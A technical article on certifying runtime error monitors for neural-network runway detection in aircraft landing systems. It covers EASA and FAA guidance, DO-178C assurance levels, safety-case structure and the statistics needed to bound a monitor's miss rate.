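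When alarms are very rare, people may stop paying close attention. Renault, the manufacturer, worried about this with the inspectors at the same factory, where nearly all the welds were good. A pilot supervising a landing system that almost always works may likewise take longer to respond than the five seconds assumed in the time budget. Engineers can measure that delay in a flight simulator by testing pilots who don't know when a failure will come, with realistic rates of true and false alarms.

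## What certification authorities ask of a monitored network

An aviation authority has to approve a monitored landing system before an airline can use it. The approval process assumes that people deliberately wrote every part of the software. That is true of a landing-cone check, but not of the monitored network, and only partly true of most detectors.

### How authorities approve ordinary flight software

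Engineers first list the ways a function can fail and rate each failure, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for runway guidance. The worst rating determines the function's development assurance level (DAL) under the SAE ARP4754 guideline. DO-178C then sets out what the software team must do at each level.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
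| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition in a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount of code |

Much of the work is tracing requirements to code and tests. For example, the monitor might be required to raise an alarm when the aircraft is more than 4 degrees to one side of the runway axis. A reviewer can trace this requirement to the line of code that makes the comparison, and then to tests at 3.9 and 4.1 degrees. The reviewer can also trace each line of code back to a requirement. A line that serves no requirement is a defect, because nobody knows what it might do in flight.

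*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes which certification steps fail for a neural network. Since nobody specifies how the network should recognise a runway, a reviewer cannot trace its weights to requirements or tell which weights are unnecessary. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is also useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test image can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

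The rest of the process still works. Engineers can rate the hazards and check by conventional means that the code multiplies the weights correctly. EASA has introduced learning assurance to cover the missing steps. This is a planned set of activities to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with new data.

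### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

1. Engineers set requirements for the system and for its learned component.
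2. They collect, label and process data for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate architectures and the training environment.
4. They train and validate models until they find the best one.
5. They evaluate that model on the test data and study its failures, which feed into the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
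7. They check that the converted model is still fast and accurate enough.
8. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that everyone used it correctly.
9. They verify the requirements of the complete system.

An engineer who fits a detector to her own network has to repeat several of these steps for the detector. In step 5, Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same data can invalidate the guarantees, so developers must control it carefully. The same applies to choosing one of Monitizer's 19 detectors. Suppose each detector really catches 80% of errors, and the engineer tests them all on the same 100 wrong outputs. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 87% by luck alone, so she needs fresh images to measure the detector she chooses.

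Steps 6 and 7 matter because a detector that reads the network's internal values can be more sensitive to the conversion than the network itself. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's performance dropped to chance level on a different processor. Testing only whether the converted network still finds runways would not have revealed this.

Cima and colleagues also explain why out-of-distribution detection belongs in the safety assessment. A guarantee about performance on new data holds only if the new data come from the distribution identified during development, so checking this is "an essential prerequisite". A simple calculation shows what such a check is worth. Let *e* be the network's error rate on familiar images, *q* the share of unfamiliar images in service, and *m* the share of those that the monitor accepts. Nothing is known about errors on unfamiliar images, so the cautious assumption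 is that all of them are wrong. Wrong outputs without an alarm then make up at most

(1 − *q*)*e* + *qm*

of all images. With *e* at 0.1% and *q* at 1%, this is 1.1% without a monitor and 0.2% with one that flags nine out of ten unfamiliar images. The difficulty is that *m* depends on which unfamiliar images turn up.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which a statistical certificate covers a stated range of disturbances and a monitor starts an emergency manoeuvre when conditions leave that range. The paper suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required number of samples, and gives a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence as an example. The inequality requires *n* ≥ ln(1/0.01) / (2*t*²) samples, where *t* is the margin of error. If *t* is no larger than the failure limit, this is at least about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or 2.4 billion years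 of video at 30 frames a second. Such a certificate may suit modest targets, but it cannot support the 10⁻⁹ limit, which is the strictest in aviation.

### Objectives for the data and the monitor

EASA's main guidance is its *Concept Paper Issue 02*, which numbers its objectives. "DM" stands for data management, "LM" for learning management and "EXP" for explainability. These bear most directly on a monitored network:

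| Objective | What the applicant should show |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data are correct, complete and representative |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The model meets suitable performance measures on independent data |
| LM-04 | The expected performance on new data has a quantified bound |
| LM-06 | Changes made to the model for the aircraft's computer do not degrade it |
| LM-16 | Verification covers the whole ODD |
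| EXP-05 | The system can monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | The system can monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits |
| EXP-07 | The system can monitor whether confidence in the outputs is high enough |

For EXP-05, the landing-cone rules check the range of the inputs, but checking their distribution requires a detector that compares images with the training data. An engineer could meet EXP-06 with plausibility checks on the rectangle or the runway corners, and EXP-07 with a measure of uncertainty such as the predicted ellipses of Klushyn and colleagues.

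None of these three objectives requires a monitor on the network's internal values. A box monitor or a Mahalanobis distance is one possible way to meet them, but the engineer has to argue that it meets them. The objectives also don't set a maximum miss rate, which has to come from the safety assessment of the particular aircraft.

Every input check depends on a good definition of the operational design domain (ODD). EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of its learned component. For example, a landing system may be allowed to operate at night because it has instruments for that, while its camera network works only in daylight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a procedure for deriving the component's ODD. In a test on a collision-avoidance system, the procedure produced a more detailed ODD than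 earlier ODDs for the same use.

EASA wants evidence that the ODD has no gaps, which is harder to provide when the ODD is more detailed. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the range of operating conditions into small cells and assessing the data and the model's stability in each. The landing cone of Dario and colleagues limits six quantities, and dividing each into ten gives a million cells. The 12,212 training images in LARD could occupy at most 1.2% of them, and accounting for weather, lighting or runway type would add more cells. An applicant therefore has to choose coarser cells or argue that some combinations do not matter, and a monitor could be set to flag inputs that fall in cells that remain empty.

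### Which EASA documents have legal force

Three EASA documents are easily confused, and none of them is binding law yet.

| Document | Published | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Guidance, in use |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal, comments closed 10 March 2026 |
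| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds advanced automation and further kinds of AI | Draft, comments closed 12 August 2026 |

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, and does not guarantee that following it will lead to approval. However, EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular project will deal with an unresolved question. An applicant who has agreed to such an item must satisfy it.

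Authorities can also write a special condition when existing rules do not cover a technology. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is one such condition for small aeroplanes. It explains that the current certification specifications, including paragraphs 23.2500 and 23.2510 on systems and their safety, are inadequate for machine learning.

EASA lists Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in two parts, an explanatory note and the proposed specifications, called DS.AI, with accepted ways of complying with them. Ryan reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments on the proposal. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes NPA 2025-07 as only the first step. The general specifications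 do not cover everything a manufacturer needs to know about a landing system, and the rest will have to wait for the rules specific to each area.

The new material in Proposed Issue 03 also affects landing systems. Guidance displayed to a pilot is Level 1 in EASA's classification, and a system that lands the aircraft under a pilot's supervision would probably be Level 2. When EASA (2026) released the draft, it said Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. A system that lands an aircraft with nobody able to take over would be Level 3. A monitor matters most in such a system, because no pilot can notice a mistake that the monitor misses.

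### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its requirements for high-risk systems to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it makes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness.

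NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that section. It is meant to cover the areas of aviation named in Article 108 first, and others later. The Act will therefore affect aircraft manufacturers mainly through aviation rules that EASA helps to write.

The Act does not explicitly require a runtime monitor. Its article on robustness mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, and its article on human oversight requires that people be able to notice anomalies and intervene. A monitor with a warning light could help with both. But EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, cautions that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking applicants how alerts, override and training work, and whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong. Expecting a pilot to recognise a false runway position within five seconds, close to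 the ground, may be unrealistic.

### The joint standard and the FAA

Many applicants are waiting for a standard called SAE ARP6983 in the United States and EUROCAE ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee from industry, authorities and universities is writing it to fill the gap between the system-level guidelines and DO-178C. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that EASA will recognise it as a means of compliance, so an applicant who follows it would meet the corresponding rules.

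The standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in June 2027.

The first edition will also be limited to components up to level C that are trained on labelled data before flight and do not change afterwards. An applicant cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

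EASA worries that the draft standard may come too late for its rulemaking. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model performs. The FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes, and completeness of the data.

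The FAA defines intended behaviour as the model's output inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour as its output outside it. An ODD monitor can therefore guard against unintended behaviour. But the taxiway on a clear day lies inside the ODD, so the network's mistake there counts as an error in intended behaviour. The applicant has to account for it under precision and expected error, and an ODD monitor would not help.

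The FAA has no general rules for approving neural networks comparable to EASA's proposed specifications. Its 2024 roadmap favours using existing processes, starting with low-risk applications, and settling special questions project by project in documents called issue papers. The best-known example is a Collins Aerospace function, only level D, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs too much computing power. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance based on a description of the network and its ODD, its training data and its test results.

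That agreement is a useful precedent for the kind of evidence required, but a landing network is a much harder case. Collins can presumably run the original algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, whereas nobody has an algorithm that gives the right runway position for every image.

### What assurance level the monitor needs

DO-178C has long-standing requirements for safety monitors in conventional software. The monitor must be assigned the software level that matches the most severe failure of the function it monitors. It must detect the failures that matter, and no single fault may disable both the monitor and the function.

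Under this rule, the hazard ratings of Balduzzi and colleagues lead to different levels for the two uses of runway guidance. If a pilot uses the guidance, undetected wrong guidance is rated Major, so the monitor needs level C. If the aircraft lands itself, the same failure is rated Catastrophic, so the monitor needs level A. Loss of the monitoring function has the same ratings in each case and so leads to the same levels.

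Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose learned components contain no items at level A or B. For now, this would rule out a learned monitor for the autonomous landing. A learned detector could run alongside a level A monitor and provide extra warnings, but the safety assessment could not rely on it.

Even the pilot's display is a borderline case, because EASA allows for failures up to Hazardous in this role, which would call for level B. A landing network's eligibility may therefore depend on one disputed hazard rating, which could depend on how reliably a pilot in clear weather would notice wrong guidance.

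### Whether a monitor can lower the demands on the network

In conventional systems, DO-178C allows a monitored function a lower software level if its monitor meets the conditions above. The level then depends on what happens when the function is lost instead of when it gives wrong results. ARP4754 offers a similar trade-off. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail, engineers may develop one at level A and the other at level C, or both at level B.

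This approach would be ideal for landing. A simple level A monitor would compare the position estimated from the camera with an independent measurement, so the network could be developed at level C, which the new standard covers. Run-time assurance uses the same idea.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA currently gives a learned component no credit or reduction in level simply because it is part of a larger system. On a plain reading, the network in an autonomous landing system stays at level A and is ineligible, however good the monitor is. The FAA likewise gave the cruising-altitude network no relief for being a sub-component.

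One reason for this caution is that the trade-off assumes that the two parts fail independently, which is doubtful when both depend on the same camera or training data. It also assumes that the monitor detects the relevant failures, but the three monitors of Dario and colleagues together missed about half of the network's errors.

The restriction may still be too broad. A detector that reads the network's own features offers weak protection. A conventional comparison with a separate sensor shares little with the network and can meet level A by established methods. Treating both alike gives manufacturers less reason to build the sensor comparison, which is the better of the two. EASA intends to revisit the restriction as assurance methods improve, and runtime monitors are among the methods it is exploring as a means of compliance.

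A monitor can be useful for approval even if it does not reduce the level. Besides following the right process, an applicant must show that failures are rare enough, and the monitor's measured performance may count as evidence of this. Suppose that, without a monitor, the pilot's display gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for a Major failure is once in 100,000 hours, so the monitor may miss at most 1% of these events if no other safeguard exists.

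To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 99% of the network's failures, an engineer needs 299 independent failures, all of them detected, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the monitor misses one, she needs 473 failures with no other misses. Hundreds of frames from one bad landing approach count as roughly one independent failure, so she may have to produce most of the failures in a simulator and then show that they resemble real ones.

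### Approving a learned monitor

The draft standard defines a machine learning constituent as one or more trained models together with the data processing needed to run them. A landing-cone check falls outside this definition, so engineers can develop it under DO-178C at any level, provided they keep it separate from the network. An autoencoder is a trained model, so it needs separate learning assurance, with its own data, performance measures and tests.

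Most detectors combine conventional software with elements derived from training data. A box monitor, for example, uses conventional code to compare numbers with bounds that come from training images. The table below gives a plausible classification of detectors, though an authority could classify them differently.

| Monitor | What it learns from data | Likely route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Landing-cone rules | Nothing | DO-178C |
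| Image properties | A few cut-offs | DO-178C for the code, plus evidence for the cut-offs |
| Box monitor | Bounds for many internal values | DO-178C for the code, and probably learning assurance for the bounds |
| Autoencoder | All its weights | Full learning assurance |

The two conventional parts of a box monitor, its code and its list of bounds, are easy to verify. A reviewer can check the code and recalculate every bound from the training images, but these checks do not prove that the network is right when values fall inside the bounds. A simple learned monitor therefore makes part of the approval easier, but the hardest question is the same as for a complicated one.

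Retraining the network makes approval harder, because the engineer has to refit the box monitor and repeat its tests. The landing-cone rules change only if the ODD does. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that an applicant who moves to a different computer must also analyze which objectives to reassess. An operator who expects frequent updates has an economic reason to prefer monitors that do not depend on the network's internals.

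### Whether the selection tool needs qualification

Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can trust its output. EASA's September paper proposes a risk-based test for AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, so more detailed guidance may follow.

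Monitizer mostly runs ordinary search procedures, so it is not obviously an AI-based tool. But the established rules for software tools lead to much the same result. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest.

| How the engineer uses the tool | Monitor at level C | Monitor at level A |
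|---|---|---|
| Its settings go into the aircraft unchecked | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
| Its test results serve as evidence | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It suggests a detector, and she verifies everything independently | None | None |

TQL-1 is about as demanding as writing level A flight software, so it is unrealistic for a research tool built on large open-source libraries. At level A, the tool would need TQL-4 instead of TQL-5 if its results also justified skipping other checks.

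It is practical to treat the tool as a source of suggestions. The engineer takes the detector it recommends, recalculates the stored values with separately written code, and measures false alarms and misses on the aircraft's own computer, using images the tool has never seen. Running the same program again would not be an independent check. If the tool reads a score in the wrong direction, as may have happened with the nearest-neighbour detector on inverted digits, it will repeat the mistake.

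Independent verification can show that the chosen monitor is good enough, but not that it is the best of the 19. This should not matter for approval, which depends on whether the monitor meets its requirements. A poor search might leave the operator with more false alarms than necessary, but it cannot make an inadequate monitor pass a sound test.

The same reasoning applies to the software used for training. Under objective LM-03, the applicant must identify the training environment but needs to qualify it only if claiming credit for it. EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

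### Cars and medical devices

Carmakers work with two documents on similar problems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a shadow. Manufacturers must look for such situations before release and keep watching for new ones in the field. They can, for example, restrict a function when the car leaves its ODD. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI and treats runtime monitors and redundant components as possible safety measures. Neither document prescribes a particular detector or a maximum miss rate.

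Cars differ from aircraft mainly in how much credit a monitor can receive. The car industry's general safety standard, ISO 26262, lets engineers divide a demanding safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts. At the extreme, the monitor carries the full requirement and the monitored function needs only ordinary quality management. A carmaker can therefore use the kind of argument that EASA currently rejects for learned components in aircraft. A car also usually has an easier fallback, because it can slow down and stop.

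The EU's Medical Device Regulation focuses on monitoring over months and years. It requires manufacturers to collect and analyse experience with their devices in use, in proportion to the risk. It does not require a detector that checks each output, so a manufacturer can comply by noticing and correcting a pattern of errors later. On an aircraft, that correction would come too late for the landing approach on which the network first fails.

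## Assembling the justification for a chosen detector

An engineer who has chosen a detector must justify the choice to a reviewer who took no part in it. She does this with a safety case, which sets out her claims about the monitor, the evidence for each claim and her assumptions. The reviewer can then question each claim separately instead of accepting or rejecting the test results as a whole.

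### Goals, strategies and evidence

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram of labelled boxes joined by arrows. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals together establish a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other boxes record the conditions under which a claim applies (context) and what the engineer takes for granted (assumptions). *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) also expresses the boxes and their links in formal logic, which could let software search for goals that lack evidence.

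In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that earlier safety cases for automated driving did not connect the performance of individual components to overall safety targets. One included a limit on crashes per million miles and a success rate for recognising traffic lights, but did not show how the second affected the first. The paper's template, ISCaP, calculates this connection. For each dangerous situation, the engineer multiplies how often it arises by how often the network makes a hazardous mistake in it and by how often such a mistake ends in a crash. The sum of these products, plus an allowance for unlisted situations, must stay within a total risk budget.

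Salvi and colleagues filled in this template for a car approaching a stopped car. They assumed that there is a stopped car every 500 metres, that the rate of hazardous mistakes is 23%, and that every such mistake causes a crash. At 40 km/h, this gives 80 encounters and about 18 crashes an hour. They leave an expert to judge whether the bound is acceptable, and no expert could accept this one. But the expert can see how it was calculated, including that it treats one missed image as a crash, although in their scenario a crash takes 14 missed images in a row.

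### A safety case that outsiders can check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a monitored network, along with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A small YOLO network detects pedestrians, and an autoencoder rejects objects unlike those in training, so the car does not brake for something harmless. The case follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York that calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. One company led the development of the network, and another led the final tests on data the developers had never used.

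Everything is public, so readers can find the weak points. In the final test, on images of objects up to 80 metres away, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It rejected 1.8% of the network's correct detections, compared with 0.02% on the developers' test data. The final test used three new pedestrian models, including a child and a construction worker, and at least one of them was probably unlike the autoencoder's training images. The system still met its requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

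Another requirement is that the system miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the limit used in the results is 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

The evidence for the monitor itself is thin. All the unfamiliar objects were simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. In the final test, the monitor rejected them all within 80 metres, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to a deer. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of such negative examples. The equivalent for a landing system would be testing the monitor on plain grey rectangles instead of real taxiways and motorways.

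### The rate of undetected errors

The number that matters most in the runway monitor's safety case is how often the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent. Let *e* be the network's error rate and *m* the share of those errors that the monitor misses. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(error and no alarm) = P(error) × P(no alarm | error) = *e* × *m*.

If all errors count equally, this is the residual hazard of Guerin and colleagues. The formula requires *m* to come from the same errors counted in *e*, but it does not require the network and the monitor to fail independently.

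Multiplying the network's error rate by the miss rate *m* gives the rate of undetected errors only if both are measured on the same kind of images. Images with artificial noise are easy to generate by the thousand, but a miss rate measured on them may not hold for ordinary images. The image check of Dario and colleagues missed none of the network's errors under strong Gaussian noise. Multiplying that zero by the network's 20.2% error rate on ordinary images gives no undetected errors. On the ordinary images themselves, the check missed about 80% of the errors, so 16.1% of those images had undetected errors.

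A result on noise can be used if it is weighted by how common noise is. If *w*ⱼ is the share of images taken in condition *j*, then

rate of undetected errors = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × *e*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ.

ISCaP divides the network's mistakes in the same way, by conditions such as rain or low light. If 1% of images had strong noise, the check's perfect result on them would lower the total from 16.1% to 15.9%.

When a network outputs a number, such as the position of a runway corner, someone must also decide how large a deviation counts as an error. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes measuring the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is above a set limit. It lists converting such a rate into a probability of failure per flight hour as future work.

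### A worked argument for one runway monitor

In this invented example, a runway network shows guidance to the pilot of a light aircraft on a display, and the engineer has chosen a Mahalanobis detector applied to one of the network's last layers. Undetected wrong guidance is a Major failure, limited to one per 100,000 flight hours. Assuming one approach per flight hour, the main part of her safety case could look like this.

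| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Dangerously wrong guidance reaches the pilot without an alarm on at most 1 approach in 100,000 |
| C1 | Context | Pilot's display, clear daylight, inside the landing cone, listed runways only, one version of the network, camera and computer |
| C2 | Context | Hazards covered: the network marks a taxiway or the wrong runway, or misplaces the corners beyond a stated limit |
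| S1 | Strategy | Multiply the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate |
| G2 | Goal | The network makes a dangerous error on at most 1 approach in 1,000 |
| Sn2 | Solution | 11 such errors in 20,000 recorded approaches |
| G3 | Goal | The monitor misses at most 1% of these errors |
| Sn3 | Solution | No misses in 368 independent errors, 11 from flights and 357 from a simulator |
| G4 | Goal | At most 1% of normal approaches contain a false alarm |
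| Sn4 | Solution | Threshold calibrated on 999 normal approaches, then 150 false alarms in 19,989 others |
| A1 | Assumption | The simulated errors resemble those that occur in flight |
| A2 | Assumption | The pilot notices the alarm and stops using the guidance in time |

G4 does not support G1, but without it G3 would be trivial to satisfy. As *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out, a monitor that warns on every input makes the network safe but results in bad performance. C2 leaves out a frozen camera and errors in the runway database because this detector would not detect them, so other checks have to cover them.

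The safety case also records the alternatives and why she rejected them. Neither the landing-cone check nor the image-property check can distinguish a runway from a taxiway, and the image-property check was hardly better than random rejection in the published runway study. Softmax is meaningless for a network with only one class. A box monitor missed 9 of 150 errors in her comparison. A check against satellite navigation missed none, but it had no usable signal on 4% of approaches. She installs it as a second check and claims no credit for it.

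Several discoveries would invalidate the argument. G3 fails if the monitor misses even one of the 368 errors. A1 fails if the detector reacts to some peculiarity of simulated images, such as unnaturally sharp edges, instead of to the network's mistakes. A2 fails if pilots in a flight simulator respond too late. If any item in C1 changes, she has to check the evidence again.

A miss rate of 1% is also far lower than any in the published runway results. Dario and colleagues' box monitor missed about 80% of errors on ordinary images. If G3 used that miss rate, the rate of undetected errors would be 80 times the limit.

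### How many errors the test must include

The earlier figure of 299 failures for a miss rate of 1% follows from a general rule. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent errors, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Independent errors needed, with no misses |
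|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The safety case above uses 368 errors instead of 299 because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, *e* and *m*. If each has a bound with 95% confidence, we can only be sure of 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Raising the confidence to 97.5% for each bound requires 368 errors and restores 95% confidence for the product. At 97.5% confidence, the bound on *e* from 11 errors in 20,000 approaches is 0.98 per 1,000, just inside G2.

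Azeem and colleagues in Monitizer and Salay and colleagues in ISCaP both use a normal approximation for the confidence interval. Its width is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured rate. If the test records no misses, *p* is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, however many errors the test contained.

The exact alternative is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *k* misses in *n* errors, it is the value of *p* that solves

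Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* errors out of *n*. Standard statistical software computes it. These are the upper bounds for a test with 300 errors:

| Misses | Measured miss rate | Normal approximation | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.88% | 1.57% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.94% | 2.56% |

If the monitor missed once, an engineer using the approximation would wrongly conclude that there is enough data to show that it meets a 1% limit.

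Collecting the errors is harder than doing the calculation. If the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 approaches, collecting 299 natural errors would take about 299,000 approaches. If no error went undetected in that many approaches, the flights alone would bound the product of *e* and *m* at about 1 in 100,000, and the engineer would not need to estimate the two separately. Estimating them separately therefore saves flying only if she can produce errors on purpose. For this reason, most of the errors in her safety case come from a simulator, and the case depends heavily on assumption A1.

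### Why thousands of frames are not thousands of cases

Dario and colleagues' test set has 2,212 images, and the network failed on about 447 of them. If a monitor had caught all 447 failures, the 3/*n* rule would put its miss rate below 0.7%. But the images show only 79 runways, an average of 28 images each. A taxiway that misleads both the network and the monitor may do so in every image of the runway beside it.

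A common correction for such clusters is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of cases per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If the 447 errors were spread evenly over the runways, *k* would be 5.7. With *ρ* at 0.5, they would be worth about 134 independent errors. With *ρ* at 1, they would be worth 79, and the bound would be 3.7% instead of 0.7%. An engineer who does not know *ρ* should count runways.

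In the stopped-car example, the risk depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. If the network misses the car in 23% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 14 given images is about one in 770 million. If a single cause affects all 14 images, the chance is 23%. Salay and colleagues explain that both patterns occur. Rain may disturb each image separately, but a reflective surface keeps causing the same mistake.

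### Testing the chosen detector on fresh data

The best of many detectors may owe part of its score to luck, even if it missed no errors in testing. Suppose all 19 detectors in Monitizer miss exactly 1% of errors, and the engineer tests them on the same 299 errors. Each detector has a 5% chance of missing none. If their results vary independently, the chance that at least one misses none is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. In practice the results would be correlated, which makes this less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

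She can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% by 19, which raises the number of errors she needs from 299 to 592. Or she can choose a detector first and then test only that one on 299 new errors.

Monitizer tunes detectors on validation data and evaluates them on separate test data. This evaluates each detector fairly, but once she uses the test results to choose between detectors, they are no longer an independent test of the one she chose. She therefore needs four datasets: one to train the network, one to fit the detectors and their thresholds, one to compare them, and one for a single final test. Each runway should appear in only one dataset if she wants to claim that the monitor works on new runways.

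If the engineer adjusts the threshold after failing the final test and then repeats the test on the same images, the test has become part of the tuning. The reviewer should therefore ask for a log of every detector and setting she tried, because a perfect result on the nineteenth attempt is much weaker evidence than one on the first.

### Retesting after the network changes

Retraining a network can improve it while raising the monitor's miss rate. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that learned to place a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model judged from images whether each attempt had succeeded. They focused on failures in which the arm holds the cube over the tray without letting go.

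| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end with the cube still held | 15.9% | 1.75% |
| Share of these failures that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Undetected failures of this kind, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained robot was safer overall because its failure rate fell by a larger factor than the detector's miss rate rose. But an engineer who multiplied the new failure rate by the old miss rate would have predicted undetected failures in 0.54% of attempts, more than a third below the actual rate.

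The miss rate rose because more of the remaining failures had the cube below the rim of the tray, where the camera could not see the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such cases and none of 160 with the cube above the rim. An earlier set of test images for the same task and camera had produced no misses because every held cube in it was above the rim. Similarly, retraining a runway network might remove most of its errors in haze but leave its errors on taxiways that look just like runways.

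Guan and colleagues measured this in one simulated task, so the size of the effect will not carry over to landing. But they handled dependence carefully by treating their 20 complete training runs, rather than the thousands of attempts, as the independent cases.

ISCaP limits how much of a safety case an engineer has to redo after retraining, because its structure depends on the task and not on the particular network. In the runway example, retraining affects the evidence for G2, G3 and G4, but the hazards and the assumption about the pilot stay the same. However, much of the old collection of errors is no longer useful. If the new network handles 250 of the 368 cases correctly, only 118 are still errors, and she has to find at least 250 new ones. She also cannot use any failures she added to the training data as test cases.

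### Records from service

Records from service can reveal a bad assumption, but a system that stores images only when the alarm sounds will never record a missed detection. The operator also has to check approaches without an alarm, for example by recording the aircraft's position accurately with a separate system and comparing it with the displayed guidance after landing.

The safety case can define in advance what would count against it. If undetected errors occur at exactly the limit in G1, the chance of at least one in the first 10,000 approaches is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. One undetected error should therefore start an investigation, and two would be strong evidence that the claim is false. This rule is best written down before the first flight, when nobody has a reason to explain an event away.

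### Reviewing confidential evidence

Few operators will publish their images as SMIRK's developers did, but a reviewer does not need public data. Measuring *e* and *m* requires images, the correct answers, the network's outputs and the alarms, but not the network's weights or training data. A supplier can therefore hand over a sealed system for an independent assessor to run on images the supplier has never seen.

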